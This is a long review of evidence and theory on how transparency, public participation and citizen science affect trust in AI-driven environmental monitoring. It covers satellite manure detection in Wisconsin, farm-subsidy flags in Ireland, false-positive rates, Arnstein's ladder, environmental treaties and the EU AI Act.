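# Transparency and community engagement in AI-driven environmental monitoring: the evidence on trust and participation

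## How AI environmental monitoring works and whom it affects

AI-driven environmental monitoring is the use of machine-learning models (programs that learn patterns from labelled examples) to detect or classify things in environmental data, such as pollution, land clearing or species. Governments, companies, charities and volunteer groups use it, mostly because satellites, microphones, water sensors and automatic cameras produce more data than people can look through. Romania's government issues over 400,000 permits a month for moving timber, each with four photographs of the load, and its 200 reviewers could not check them all. Orenstein (2025), in *Using AI to Assess and Manage Environmental Risk*, a toolkit for public agencies, reports that an AI system there can review 400,000 permits in three days. Other examples in the toolkit include forest microphones that detect chainsaws in South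 America and a model that finds illegal brick kilns in satellite pictures of Bangladesh. The toolkit offers little evidence on how well any of these systems worked.

The output of such a model can lead to an inspection, a fine or a lost subsidy. Officials and researchers therefore want to know whether people trust these systems more when they hear about them, have a say in them or help collect the data. They also want to know when people resist, whether by refusing access, withdrawing, protesting, suing or sabotaging equipment.

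### From satellite image to official ruling

A trial in Wisconsin shows how this monitoring works in practice. Livestock farms there with 1,000 or more "animal units", a measure of herd size, generally may not spread liquid manure on fields in February and March, or solid manure on frozen or snow-covered ground, because the runoff pollutes streams and wells. Smaller farms are exempt. The state's Department of Natural Resources used to learn of breaches mainly from complaints. In early 2023 it tried out a satellite system built at Stanford University (Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*).

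The images came from a commercial satellite company that photographs the ground almost daily at three metres per pixel. The model was trained on 1,061 older images in which people had drawn boxes around suspected manure. This labelling was slow, and *Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, describes the time it took to train five students and staff researchers to recognise manure from above. The model draws a box around anything similar in a new image and attaches a confidence score.

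During the trial the system processed 40,995 images and sent the department 533 flags, all with a score above 0.5 and all on fields where large farms had permission to spread manure outside winter. Central office staff reviewed each flag and discarded those that were plainly shrubs, buildings or roads. Regional specialists investigated the remaining 123 by visiting fields and talking to farmers. They confirmed manure at 64 sites and ruled that 11 were clear violations.

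Of the 123 follow-ups, 112 ended without a clear violation. In 59 of them, the specialists confirmed that there was no manure. In the other 53, the model had correctly detected manure, but the farm had broken no rule that the department could clearly enforce, usually because the herd was too small or because the farmer had reportedly spread before 1 February. Satellite images don't show herd size, and whether a farm had broken the rules depended on facts that only people on the ground could supply. Rothbacher and colleagues checked older images and found that at least 18 of the 27 claims of spreading before February were true. The eleven violations were still far more than the one or two that complaints uncover in a typical year, but the department's staff doubted that the result was worth the effort.

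Other systems involve people at a different stage. In New South Wales, Australia, the state environment department compares satellite images to find cleared vegetation. *Monitoring land clearing* (2025), a fact sheet from the NSW Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water that doesn't mention machine learning, says officials then check the clearing against approvals. If they can't explain it, they phone or visit the landholder to discuss it before closing the case or investigating. Ireland automates more of the process. According to the Irish Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine's *Area Monitoring System (AMS)* (2021), algorithms assess about 1.1 million land parcels for farm subsidies year-round and give each a green, yellow or red flag, and a red flag may reduce the farmer's payment. By 2026 the number of parcels was about 1.3 million, and the Irish Farmers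 Journal (2026) reports that a red flag may lead to an online notice, a request for geotagged photographs or a visit from an inspector.

Monitoring can also fail after a leak is correctly detected if nobody acts on the alert, which leaves the people living nearby no better off. Under the United Nations' Methane Alert and Response System, AI searches satellite data for large methane leaks, analysts review the results, and the UN notifies governments and companies. *AI helping UN detect methane emissions*, published by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, credits the system with contributing to more than 40 clean-up actions since 2024. Most alerts don't lead to such action, however, and the International Energy Agency's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* calls the global response rate "relatively low".

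An agency can let the public in at any of these links, and the openings differ a good deal in what they offer.

| Step | What people can learn | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Which harm the system covers, where, and who pays | Argue for another target, or for no system |
| Collecting data | Where the sensors are and who sees the images | Host a sensor, send photographs |
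| Training the model | Code, training data, error rates | Label images; help decide how many false flags are tolerable |
| Checking a flag | The place, the date and what the image shows | Visit the site; supply a permit or a photograph |
| Official action | The ruling and the reasons for it | Explain, object, appeal |
| Afterwards | Totals of flags, errors and penalties | Press for a change in the system or the law |

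### The people concerned

AI environmental monitoring usually targets farms and factories. Undark's *In Wisconsin, Satellites Spotlight Illegal Manure Spreading* (2024) describes Mark Zinke, a Wisconsin dairy farmer with more than 1,300 cows, who had forgotten about the 56 tons of bedding and manure on his frozen alfalfa field until the state contacted him. Zinke admitted the mistake, but many other people are flagged without having made one. In Italy, satellites now check all area-based farm subsidies, and ARC2020's *The CAP Seen from Space* reports complaints from farming associations that steep plots, small fields and hedgerows often trigger alerts when no rule has been broken. The farmer then has to send photographs through an app, sometimes from a place with poor reception.

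Walkers, herders and people gathering wood turn up in the data by accident. Sandbrook, Luque-Lora and Adams (2018), in *Human Bycatch*, surveyed 235 researchers in 65 countries who used camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that photograph wildlife. Of these, 90.1% said that their latest project had photographed people, and 91.9% had not set out to do so. Yet 44.3% had used pictures of people engaged in illegal activity, and only 26.6% had decided beforehand what to do with pictures of people. The researchers judged what counted as illegal, and nobody asked the people in the pictures. Most of this concerns cameras whose images someone looks at later. The risk to people is greater when a model sends alerts within minutes. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), a paper on such a system, warns that it may alert rangers to a resident collecting firewood as well as to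 a poacher.

People who live with the pollution are more likely to complain that there is too little monitoring. A family whose well lies below a manured field has no reason to care whether the herd numbered 999 or 1,001. Rothbacher and colleagues calculate that the rules did not cover 82% of the spreading that the department confirmed. The department saw that as a weakness of the tool. The Environmental Law and Policy Center, an advocacy group that ran its own trial of the same model in the same weeks, found similar accuracy but liked the tool much better because the group also wanted to document legal pollution. AI could also continue past unfairness if it is trained on records of enforcement that unfairly targeted certain communities, as Alemohammad points out in *Data Considerations for AI Applications in Environmental Context*.

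Volunteers supply data and sometimes check the model's results. The Center recruited 15 people, who drove about 4,300 miles and spent 175 hours visiting sites the model had flagged and viewing the fields from public roads. It chose people who were willing and able to drive between sites, which was sensible but limited who could take part. Equitable participation means that people take part and benefit without systematic exclusion by income, race, gender, language, location or skill. A scheme that requires a car and free weekdays in February will struggle to meet that standard. These groups overlap, since dairy farmers, for example, also drink the groundwater.

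### Disclosure, involvement and citizen science

Disclosure means telling the public that a monitoring system exists, what it collects, how it works and who uses the results. In the OECD's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2025), the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, divides algorithmic transparency into accessibility and explainability. Accessibility means that outsiders can inspect the code, data or documentation. Explainability means that a person can get an understandable reason for a result. The partnership also says without qualification that openness creates trust, though theorists and experimenters have found the relationship more complicated.

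The researchers on the Wisconsin project made their work accessible by posting their code, the flags and the field results online. Publishing this material doesn't ensure that the people being monitored know about the monitoring. It is useful to a programmer or a journalist, but it would have been of little use to Brad Krueger, whose employee spread manure in February 2023 when it wasn't allowed. According to The Gazette, Krueger did not know about the aerial imaging, although state staff did tell at least some of the farmers that the tip had come from a satellite.

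Stakeholder involvement goes further than disclosure because the people affected take part in decisions about the system, anywhere from answering a consultation to sharing control. Researchers use the term "power delegation" for how much participants can shape a decision. It is very low when farmers can only comment on a draft notice, and high when a farmers' panel can veto the threshold for a flag.

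In citizen science, members of the public collect, classify or analyse data, or design the study. Shirk, Ballard and colleagues (2012), in *Public Participation in Scientific Research*, sort projects by how much of the research process the public shares in, and three of their five models matter most here:

- **Contributory** projects: scientists design the study and the public mainly contributes data.
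- **Collaborative** projects: scientists still design the study, but the public also helps to refine it, analyse data or spread the findings.
- **Co-created** projects: scientists and the public design the study together, and at least some participants are active in most or all of the steps.

The other two are contractual projects, in which a community asks professionals to investigate something, and independent research by people without credentials. *Harnessing Citizen Science to Support Nature-Based Flood Management* (Lacey, Andreasen and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear contributory project in Sheffield, England, where signs at 15 fixed posts invited passers-by to photograph ponds and small dams and email the pictures in. Over 26 months the project collected more than 4,500 photographs, which a simple script sorted without machine learning. The Wisconsin volunteers are harder to classify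 because they filled in a set form, as contributors do, but the researchers also held four meetings with them to hear how they were using the flags.

Shirk and colleagues separate the degree of participation from its quality, meaning how well a project's goals fit the needs and interests of the people taking part, and so do not rank co-creation above the other two models. They note that communities do not always want, or gain from, more control over research. For example, someone who enjoys photographing a pond on the way to work may not want to sit on a steering committee.

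### Trust and how researchers measure it

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system or an institution. Researchers usually measure it with a survey that asks how far respondents agree, perhaps on a scale from one to seven, that the agency does its job well, means well by people like them and is honest. They then average the answers. Some surveys ask only how much the respondent trusts the agency. Others ask about the algorithm and the official separately, which matters because people can think well of one and badly of the other. Behaviour, such as whether a landholder returns the call or a volunteer keeps sending pictures, can also indicate trust, but it is ambiguous because a landholder may return the call out of fear.

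Trustworthiness is whether a system or institution deserves people's reliance, whatever they feel about it. Judging this takes tests like the one in Wisconsin, because opinion surveys only measure how people feel. In that test, both the department and the advocacy group confirmed manure at about 35% of the flags with scores above 0.8 and at under 10% of those with scores between 0.5 and 0.6. Two organisations with different interests got similar results, which is decent evidence about the model but doesn't show what farmers think of it. The department's staff did worry about farmers' opinions, and spoke of keeping the trust of farms that were trying to comply. Researchers use "perceived trustworthiness" to mean an opinion, so it belongs with trust.

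People's trust in a monitoring system can be higher or lower than its quality warrants. They may rely on a poor system because the agency has a friendly website, or reject a good one because they dislike the agency. Raising trust is therefore a strange goal by itself. If a system makes many mistakes, an honest account of it ought to lower trust, so the drop is a success for transparency even if a study records it as a failure.

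### Why most flags can be wrong

When violations are rare, most of the people an accurate model flags can be innocent. In a hypothetical example, an agency monitors 10,000 land parcels, 200 (2%) of which break a rule. Its model catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the parcels that comply, so it flags 180 parcels that break the rule and 490 that don't.

| | Breaks the rule | Complies | Total |
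|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| No flag | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model raises 180 correct flags and 490 false ones, so 73% of the 670 flagged owners did nothing wrong. Compliant parcels outnumber the others 49 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them affects many owners. If 20% of parcels broke the rule, the same model would raise 1,800 correct flags and 400 false ones, and only 18% of the flagged owners would have done nothing wrong.

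The agency could truthfully announce that its model classifies 94.9% of parcels correctly. Disclosing only that figure would mislead an owner who has received a letter and wants to know the chance that the flag is correct, which is 27%.

The invented case is plausible. Rothbacher and colleagues estimate that only 0.16% of images picked at random would have shown manure spreading. Specialists confirmed spreading for 12% of the flags that the model sent to the state, assuming, as the department did, that the flags it rejected at the desk were false. Among the flags that passed the desk check, the share was 52%. Human checking prevented most of the needless visits to farmers, but about half of the follow-ups still found no manure.

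This is why notice, reasons and appeal matter so much. Without notice, the 490 owners learn of the system only when the penalty arrives. They also need reasons in order to respond. A letter that mentions only "satellite monitoring" gives an owner nothing to dispute, but one with the parcel, date, image and rule lets the owner send back a permit or explain that the bare patch is a farm track. Appeal is for the errors that remain after these steps. Suppose that staff check the records and clear 300 of the 490. That leaves 190 innocent owners alongside 180 offenders, and an official who has come to expect the model to be wrong about half the time. *Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time*, which introduced the model, presents it as an addition to the procedural protections of enforcement, not a substitute for them. The 20 missed violations also need a remedy,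 and the obvious one is to let neighbours report them.

### How researchers study the question

Researchers have used very different designs to study whether openness or involvement changes anything. Theoretical work proposes reasons why people might respond one way or another, and studies of laws and agency documents record what organisations promise, which may not be what they do. A survey experiment randomly gives respondents different descriptions of a situation and compares their answers. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), for instance, used a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Random assignment makes cause and effect fairly clear, but the respondents have nothing at stake, and neither scenario is environmental. A field experiment randomly assigns a real intervention to real places, firms or people, so it can measure behaviour as well as opinion, though much of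 the best work of this kind concerns environmental governance without AI. Studies of volunteers observe people who chose to take part and may miss the reasons others did not. Case reports such as that of Lacey and colleagues follow one project closely without a comparison, and surveys such as that of Sandbrook and colleagues measure practices or attitudes at one moment without showing what caused them. To compare results across studies, researchers often convert them into an effect size, a standardised measure of the strength of an effect or association.

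## Theories of why openness and involvement raise or lower trust

Political scientists developed theories of openness and trust long before governments used machine learning. These theories concern parliaments, hospitals and city halls, so applying them to AI-driven environmental monitoring takes some inference. *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) brings together many of the main ones. Its subject is perceived legitimacy, the public's belief that officials have the right to decide and that people should accept what they decide. Trust makes that belief more likely, but a farmer can accept a ruling from a department he doesn't trust.

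### Why openness might build trust

Agency theory describes arrangements where one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) who knows more about the work. Here the public is the principal and the environment department is the agent. The public has some reason to be suspicious because it can't see how hard the department works or whom it lets off. If the department publishes what it does, people can reward good work and punish bad work. Officials who expect this take more care, and the public becomes more willing to give them power. In satellite monitoring, neighbours could look up each flagged site, see what the department did about it, and trust the department more if it followed up on most sites.

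These mechanisms work only if people believe what they read, and agencies usually choose what to release. After television cameras entered meetings of the EU's Council of Ministers, Margot Wallström, then a European Commissioner, remarked that "we are gaining weight" because much longer private lunches now preceded the meetings. Sweden has had open records since the eighteenth century, yet a commission investigating its cold-war dealings with NATO had to go to London for some of the key documents. De Fine Licht and Naurin, who give both examples, reason that a realistic public would discount an agency's own account and give more weight to journalists, whistle-blowers and other outsiders. The advocacy group that ran its own trial of Wisconsin's manure model is one such outsider. Outsiders who investigate are also more likely to report bad news.

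People also need some way to act on what they learn. *25 Years of Transparency Research* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and Cucciniello, 2017) found mixed results on whether transparency makes public bodies more accountable, and the usual explanation is that citizens often have no forum where they can use the information. So agency theory supports a narrower prediction than people usually draw from it. Disclosure should raise trust in an agency that does its job, provided outsiders can check the information and citizens can punish failure.

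Procedural justice theory, from social psychology, holds that people who lose a case or a subsidy look at how the decision was made. If the official was impartial, treated them with respect and let them speak, they think better of both the decision and the institution, even though they still dislike the result. Openness matters because people can't judge a procedure they can't see. People may also regard openness as fair in itself, in which case an agency would gain trust simply by opening its files. That effect seems doubtful, since it implies that the mere impression of openness would raise trust. When Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020), in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, told Americans about their rights to government information, trust stayed flat or fell slightly.

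A farmer who loses money over a red flag should think better of the scheme if an inspector called first and listened than if the same sum was deducted automatically. *Losers' Consent in Changing Welfare States*, which surveyed people three times about welfare services, found that a chance to speak affected their political trust. The quality of the service also affected it, and the lost money will probably still matter to the farmer after a polite phone call.

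Deliberative theorists emphasize giving reasons. Officials explain their decisions in public and answer objections. This persuades some listeners, while others still disagree but see that the other side has a case, which makes the decision easier to accept. Suppose the Wisconsin department explained to a family below a manured field why the winter ban starts at 1,000 animal units. The family may accept the rule for a good reason, even if they wish it were different, but they probably won't if the explanation amounts to "that's what the law says".

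Agency theorists and deliberative theorists disagree about how people respond when officials explain a decision after making it. Agency theorists expect people to discount the explanation, because any official can come up with reasons after the event. Deliberative theorists assume that people take the reasons as sincere and judge how good they are. If so, a careful explanation afterwards will do nearly as well as letting the public watch an agency's meetings. *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, which used invented decisions in schools, found roughly this, except that open meetings did better when the people in them argued almost ideally well.

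### Why openness might damage trust

Whether openness disappoints people depends on what they expected. When someone proposed cameras in British operating theatres, surgeons feared that patients would lose faith in them on discovering how often they operate to heavy rock music, even though the music may well help them concentrate for eight hours. Similarly, someone who imagines that a satellite simply sees pollution will be unhappy to learn that most flags may be wrong and that an official removes false ones, such as shrubs and barns, by eye. People may also discover that an agency has powers they did not know about.

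Some disclosures upset people even when nobody has done anything wrong. Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock use the term "taboo trade-off" for an explicit exchange between things that people feel nobody should weigh against each other, such as lives and road budgets. Setting the threshold at which a monitoring system flags a farm is close to such a trade-off. A lower threshold catches more polluters but also sends letters to more innocent farmers, so somebody has to weigh clean wells against wrongly accused farmers, and most people would rather not hear the choice described that way. In an experiment on health-care priorities that de Fine Licht and Naurin describe, the participants who learned nothing about how the decision was made trusted the health service most.

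If disappointment lowers trust, the fall should be largest among people who began with high hopes. Confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for what one already thinks, would instead leave admirers admiring and make sceptics more sceptical. To tell the two apart, researchers have to ask people what they expect before showing them anything. *Transparency and trust*, which reports three experiments, favours the disappointment explanation and calls transparency a "hygiene factor", meaning that it wins nobody over but people mind when it falls short.

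Overload can limit the effect of transparency on trust even when the information is flattering. When an agency publishes more than people can absorb, they stop weighing the content and go by whatever is easy to judge, such as the tone of the page or what they already thought of the agency. *Transparency and Trust in Government* draws on a model from psychology in which people who know a subject weigh new information carefully, while others rely on surface cues. A full release of code and flags would then help a programmer but not a dairy farmer. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others), found that transparency had a small positive effect on average and that the effect did not grow steadily with the amount of transparency. Overload would produce that pattern, but so would several other things.

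Openness can also make records worse. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, quoted in Ripamonti's *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government* (2024), argues that people who expect everyone to read their reports write bland and evasive ones. For example, a Wisconsin inspector who doubts a farmer's claim to have spread manure before 1 February might leave that doubt out of notes that will go online.

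### Delegating to a machine

In ordinary agency theory the agent is a person or an office. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, extend it to officials who hand part of their work to AI, with the public as the ultimate principal behind them. A model has no motive to be lazy. Its output can still drift from what the officials want, because of skewed training data or a badly chosen objective, and the officials may be no better than the public at noticing. The paper is about tax, welfare and bail, and identifies three tensions, which translate easily to environmental monitoring:

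- **Assessability:** people can't tell how the system reached a result. A model gives a field a score of 0.7, and neither the farmer nor the inspector knows what in the picture produced it.
- **Dependency:** the agency loses the staff who used to do the work and can't go back. If Wisconsin's department let its regional specialists go, because the model was so good at spotting manure, it would have nobody left to find out which farms had actually broken a rule.
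- **Contestability:** people have no workable way to challenge a result. A right to human review means little if the reviewer is overworked or tends to defer to the machine.

The three researchers fear "failure by success", in which a system saves money, people like it, and the government uses it more widely before citizens notice that nobody can explain its decisions, reverse them or do without the software. In their British survey experiment, even a flattering description of government AI made people feel less in control, although it raised their trust in government.

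The theory concerns dependency and missing appeals, which are facts about institutions, but the hypotheses that Wuttke and colleagues test are about what citizens perceive. A country could keep its inspectors and a good tribunal while its farmers felt helpless, or lose both while everyone remained content. A survey of perceptions can't show whether the institutions still exist, so it would miss the problem in the second case.

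### Arnstein's ladder

Disclosure does not change who makes the decision. Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation at the US housing department, thought that who decides was what mattered, and her paper *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranked schemes by how much power citizens have over the result. Its examples came from American programmes for poor neighbourhoods. The monitoring examples in this table are invented.

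| Rung | What happens | What it might look like in monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials recruit people to powerless committees to win their support | A farmers' panel that exists for the press release |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat the people, not their complaint, as the problem | A course on "understanding satellites" for those who objected |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way | A leaflet announcing that satellites now check fields |
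| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for views and promise nothing | An online survey about false flags |
| 5. Placation | A few citizens advise, and officials decide | Two residents on a board of fifteen |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides negotiate and share decisions | The agency and residents set the flag threshold together |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold a majority or a veto | Residents hold most seats on the board that sets it |
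| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | A village owns the sensors and decides who sees the data |

Arnstein calls the bottom two rungs of her ladder nonparticipation, the next three tokenism, and the top three citizen power. She objects to tokenism because the organiser gets most of the benefit. She reproduces a French student poster that conjugates the verb "to participate" but ends with "they profit". The organiser can say that it considered all sides, while the residents, some of whom were going to three to five meetings a week, have merely "participated in participation". At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked a hostile crowd to vote by show of hands on each part of a plan, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood.

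Information can serve the organiser in the same way. In Providence, Rhode Island, a half-black, half-white neighbourhood was due to get six small playgrounds, four of them in the white part. When black representatives objected, an official gave them a long technical answer about costs per square foot. Most residents clearly didn't follow it, and they approved the plan, so in this case information overload worked in the official's favour.

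Residents usually gained power by demanding it. Of the first 75 cities in the federal Model Cities programme, about 15 shared power to any significant degree, and in all but one of those the cause was angry demands from citizens. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's application, won time to rewrite its section on participation, and gained five of eleven seats on the policy committee. They also won more than $20,000 a month for their own organisers and planners, which let them hire technicians who worked for them. A village that wanted to challenge the threshold at which an AI monitoring system flags a problem would also need money to hire its own technicians.

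Arnstein offered her ladder as a measure of power, not as a theory of trust. She thought the residents were right to distrust city hall. The ladder yields a prediction about trust only if we assume that people notice whether their contribution changed anything. Some evidence suggests that they do. De Fine Licht and Naurin quote the political scientist Stacy Ulbig's finding that "voice with little influence produces more negative reactions than no voice". This is hard to reconcile with the claim in procedural justice theory that being heard is valuable in itself. Researchers could test that claim by giving everyone a hearing and varying whether the agency then changes its plan.

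Consultation is a low rung on the ladder of participation, but it can still produce a better plan. In Denver, for example, planners had decided that poor residents needed "consumer education" because local shops overcharged them. After the residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed their pay cheques, the planners switched to setting up credit institutions. Inviting people to do more can also backfire. An agency that posts raw flags online and asks neighbours to follow them up may seem to be avoiding its own job.

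Arnstein admits that her ladder sorts people into the powerful and the powerless, although each group has its own divisions. She also lists objections to community control, including its cost and the risk of local opportunists. The divisions are harder to ignore in environmental monitoring, where one has to ask which citizens have power before asking how much they have. A board that gives farmers a majority is on the seventh rung for the farmers, but for the family drinking from the well below the field, it hands the monitoring to the people being monitored.

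### Warranted trust or public acceptance

Whether trust should rise depends on whether the system deserves it, which is a separate question from what raises or lowers trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust as warranted if it comes from the system's trustworthiness, so that making the system better or worse would change how much people trust it. If an agency halved its false flags and farmers' trust didn't change, their trust was based on something else. Trust in a good system can also be unwarranted, in which case its users are lucky that the system is good.

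A related idea is calibration, meaning that trust matches the quality of the system. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) explains that people who trust a system too much will misuse it, and people who trust it too little won't use it when they should. For example, an inspector might mistakenly treat every flag as proof or dismiss them all.

Researchers who adopt this standard can't rely on average trust. Suppose people rate two monitoring systems 4 out of 7 before learning anything about them. After an honest account of both, they rate the good one 4.6 and the bad one 2.8. Average trust has fallen from 4 to 3.7, so a study that looked only at the average would conclude that disclosure had failed, even though it moved trust in the right direction for both systems. DemocracySpot, a blog on open government, adds that checks and balances were never meant to depend on trust, since their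 designers assumed that citizens would be suspicious of governments.

Many governments nevertheless want acceptance. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Beyond Trustworthy AI*, aims to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) object that the Act conflates whether a system deserves trust with whether its risks are acceptable, and that people's actual trust may not correspond to either.

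Agencies have reasons beyond public relations to want acceptance. People follow rules more willingly when they regard them as legitimate, and monitoring depends on landowners who grant access and volunteers who keep sending photographs. There is also a democratic argument that accuracy alone doesn't give an agency the right to run a system that can cost people money if those people reject it. Experts may be wrong about what deserves trust, too. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, point out that people with a history of surveillance or discrimination can have good reason to distrust a system that meets every formal standard.

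Acceptance is a flawed target because an agency can win it by staying silent. If the least informed participants in the health-care experiment were the most trusting, an agency that wanted high ratings would keep its debates about thresholds private. The warranted-trust argument also has difficulty with taboo trade-offs. A decent agency that admits it weighed missed pollution against wrongly flagging innocent farmers may lose trust it deserved to keep. That loss should not count as a success, because a drop in trust is desirable only if the system is bad.

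The two positions nearly agree if acceptance counts only when people know the facts and could have refused. They still disagree about an accurate system that a well-informed public rejects. On the warranted-trust view the public is mistaken, while on the other view the agency should switch the system off. When monitoring can reduce a person's income, an informed refusal deserves a lot of weight, but it must reflect the views of the people who drink the water as well as those who spread the manure.

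Several of the predictions conflict, so a study that measured the right things could favour one theory over another.

| Theory or argument | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency theory | Disclosure raises trust in agencies that do well, if outsiders can check it and citizens can act on it | Trust rises as much when nobody can check or act |
| Procedural justice | Losers accept a result more readily after fair treatment and a hearing | Only the result matters to them |
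| Deliberative theory | Good reasons raise acceptance, even among people who still disagree | Good and poor reasons work equally well |
| Disappointment effect | Trust falls where reality is worse than people expected, most among the hopeful | Trust falls as much among those who expected no better |
| Information overload | Past some point, more detail stops helping, first for newcomers to the subject | Newcomers' trust and understanding keep rising with detail |
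| Principal-agent account of AI | Useful AI raises trust but lowers people's sense of control, and news of opacity, lock-in or missing appeals lowers both | People's sense of control survives such news |
| Arnstein's ladder, read as a theory of trust | Trust follows real influence, and token consultation leaves it flat or lower | Consultation that changes nothing works as well as shared decisions |
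| Warranted-trust argument | Honest disclosure raises trust in good systems and lowers it in bad ones | Trust moves the same way whatever the system's quality |

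## What laws and guidance require and what organisations do

The law in many countries requires agencies to offer some openness, whether it builds trust or damages it. The rules come from two bodies of law that overlap little. Environmental treaties give the public rights over information and decisions, but their drafters didn't have machine learning in mind. AI law does address machine learning, though it mostly leaves out the environment. The evidence in this section consists of legal texts, public registers, written guidance and one survey of developers. The documents can establish what an agency owes people, and comparing them with practice can expose a gap. They can't show whether anyone trusts a monitoring system more as a result, because none of this evidence comes from surveying the public.

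### Rights under environmental treaties

The Aarhus Convention, a treaty adopted in 1998, gives the public rights to information, participation and access to justice. It has been in force since 2001 and has more than 45 parties, including the EU, nearly all of them in Europe and Central Asia. The United States has never joined.

Under the Aarhus Convention, anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority normally has a month to reply. Environmental information includes information in any form on the state of air, water and soil and on activities that affect them. A satellite image of a manured field should qualify, and so should the flag that a model attached to it. It is less clear whether code and training data qualify, since the Convention doesn't mention algorithms, although it does cover the assumptions behind environmental decisions.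 Authorities can refuse a request in order to protect personal data, trade secrets or a criminal investigation, but they have to interpret these exceptions narrowly. Under the EU directive that implements the right, they can't use personal data or trade secrets as a reason to withhold information on emissions. An Irish family asking about slurry in the next field would therefore have a stronger case than someone asking for every flag in the county, provided that slurry counts as an emission.

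Private companies sometimes run the sensors. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a private body counts as a public authority if it provides a public service, such as an environmental one, under special legal powers. A privatised water company can therefore be required to answer public requests for information. The firm that sells it software probably isn't, except for requests about data it holds on the water company's behalf.

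The right to participate is narrower. The public can take part early, while all options are open, when an authority decides whether to permit certain projects, such as refineries and very large pig or poultry units. The authority must take due account of their views, which counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Looser duties apply to environmental plans and programmes, which might include a national inspection plan that relied on AI. Buying a monitoring model is not on the list of projects, so residents can lack a legal say in the threshold at which a satellite flags a pig farm, even if they had one in whether the farm opened.

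Access to justice means that people can go to a court or another independent body if an authority refuses them information or excludes them from a decision. Within limits that each country sets, they can also challenge companies and authorities that break environmental law. These procedures must not be prohibitively expensive. Neighbours who obtained ignored flags could use them in a challenge of this kind. The right is much less useful to farmers who were wrongly flagged, because they have to rely on ordinary administrative appeals. People can also complain to the Convention's Compliance Committee, which can make recommendations but can't force a government to follow them.

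The Escazú Agreement gives similar rights in Latin America and the Caribbean. Governments adopted it in Costa Rica in 2018, it took effect in April 2021, and more than fifteen countries have joined. It obliges authorities to help vulnerable groups, including Indigenous peoples, to make requests and get answers. It was the first treaty with specific protections for environmental defenders, the people who face threats for opposing logging, mining or dams. A forest sensor that helps rangers find loggers could also reveal where a defender walks each day, so publishing all the data would be the wrong policy in some places.

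### Whether monitoring is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. These duties include risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database, according to *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a note by the law firm Jones Day. For systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, the duties were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

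The start dates of some other transparency duties did not change. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, mentions the duties for deepfakes and for systems that interact directly with people. A farm agency's chatbot has to make clear that it is a machine, but this duty doesn't apply to a model that sorts satellite pictures.

Most environmental monitoring doesn't seem to be high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and covers particular uses in eight areas, such as biometrics, education and migration, but the environment isn't one of them. The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, show where monitoring might still count as high-risk.

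| Area | What the draft counts as high-risk | Why most monitoring falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Water supply | Safety components used by operators that a government has designated as critical, such as a system that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water | A river sensor that prompts an inspection isn't a safety component of the water supply |
| Public benefits | Systems that judge a person's eligibility for essential assistance, such as healthcare, social security or housing | Farm subsidies aren't among the examples |
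| Law enforcement | Certain uses in criminal cases, such as profiling people or judging the reliability of evidence | Administrative enforcement and the mapping of places don't count |

Farm subsidies are the most borderline case. The Commission treats sole traders as natural persons, which would include most family farmers. It also regards a system that only flags benefit claims for a human to investigate as high-risk, because a flag can lead to delay and refusal. By that reasoning, Ireland's red flags would also be high-risk if farm payments were "essential public assistance". The draft describes this as help that people need to take part fully in society or to improve their standard of living, and that recipients typically depend on. A hill farmer who lives on the payments might fit that description and a farming company would not, but the draft does not settle the question.

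The Commission's example for enforcement is a customs system that flags goods for possible breaches of rules on food safety, waste or the environment. It falls outside the list of high-risk uses because its purpose is to check compliance. If officials also used it to detect crimes, it could be high-risk, but only if it did one of the specific things listed. A fine that a country calls administrative may still be criminal in EU law if it is severe or meant to punish. The draft also excludes police gunshot detectors because they analyse sounds, not people. A forest microphone that picks up chainsaws would presumably be excluded too.

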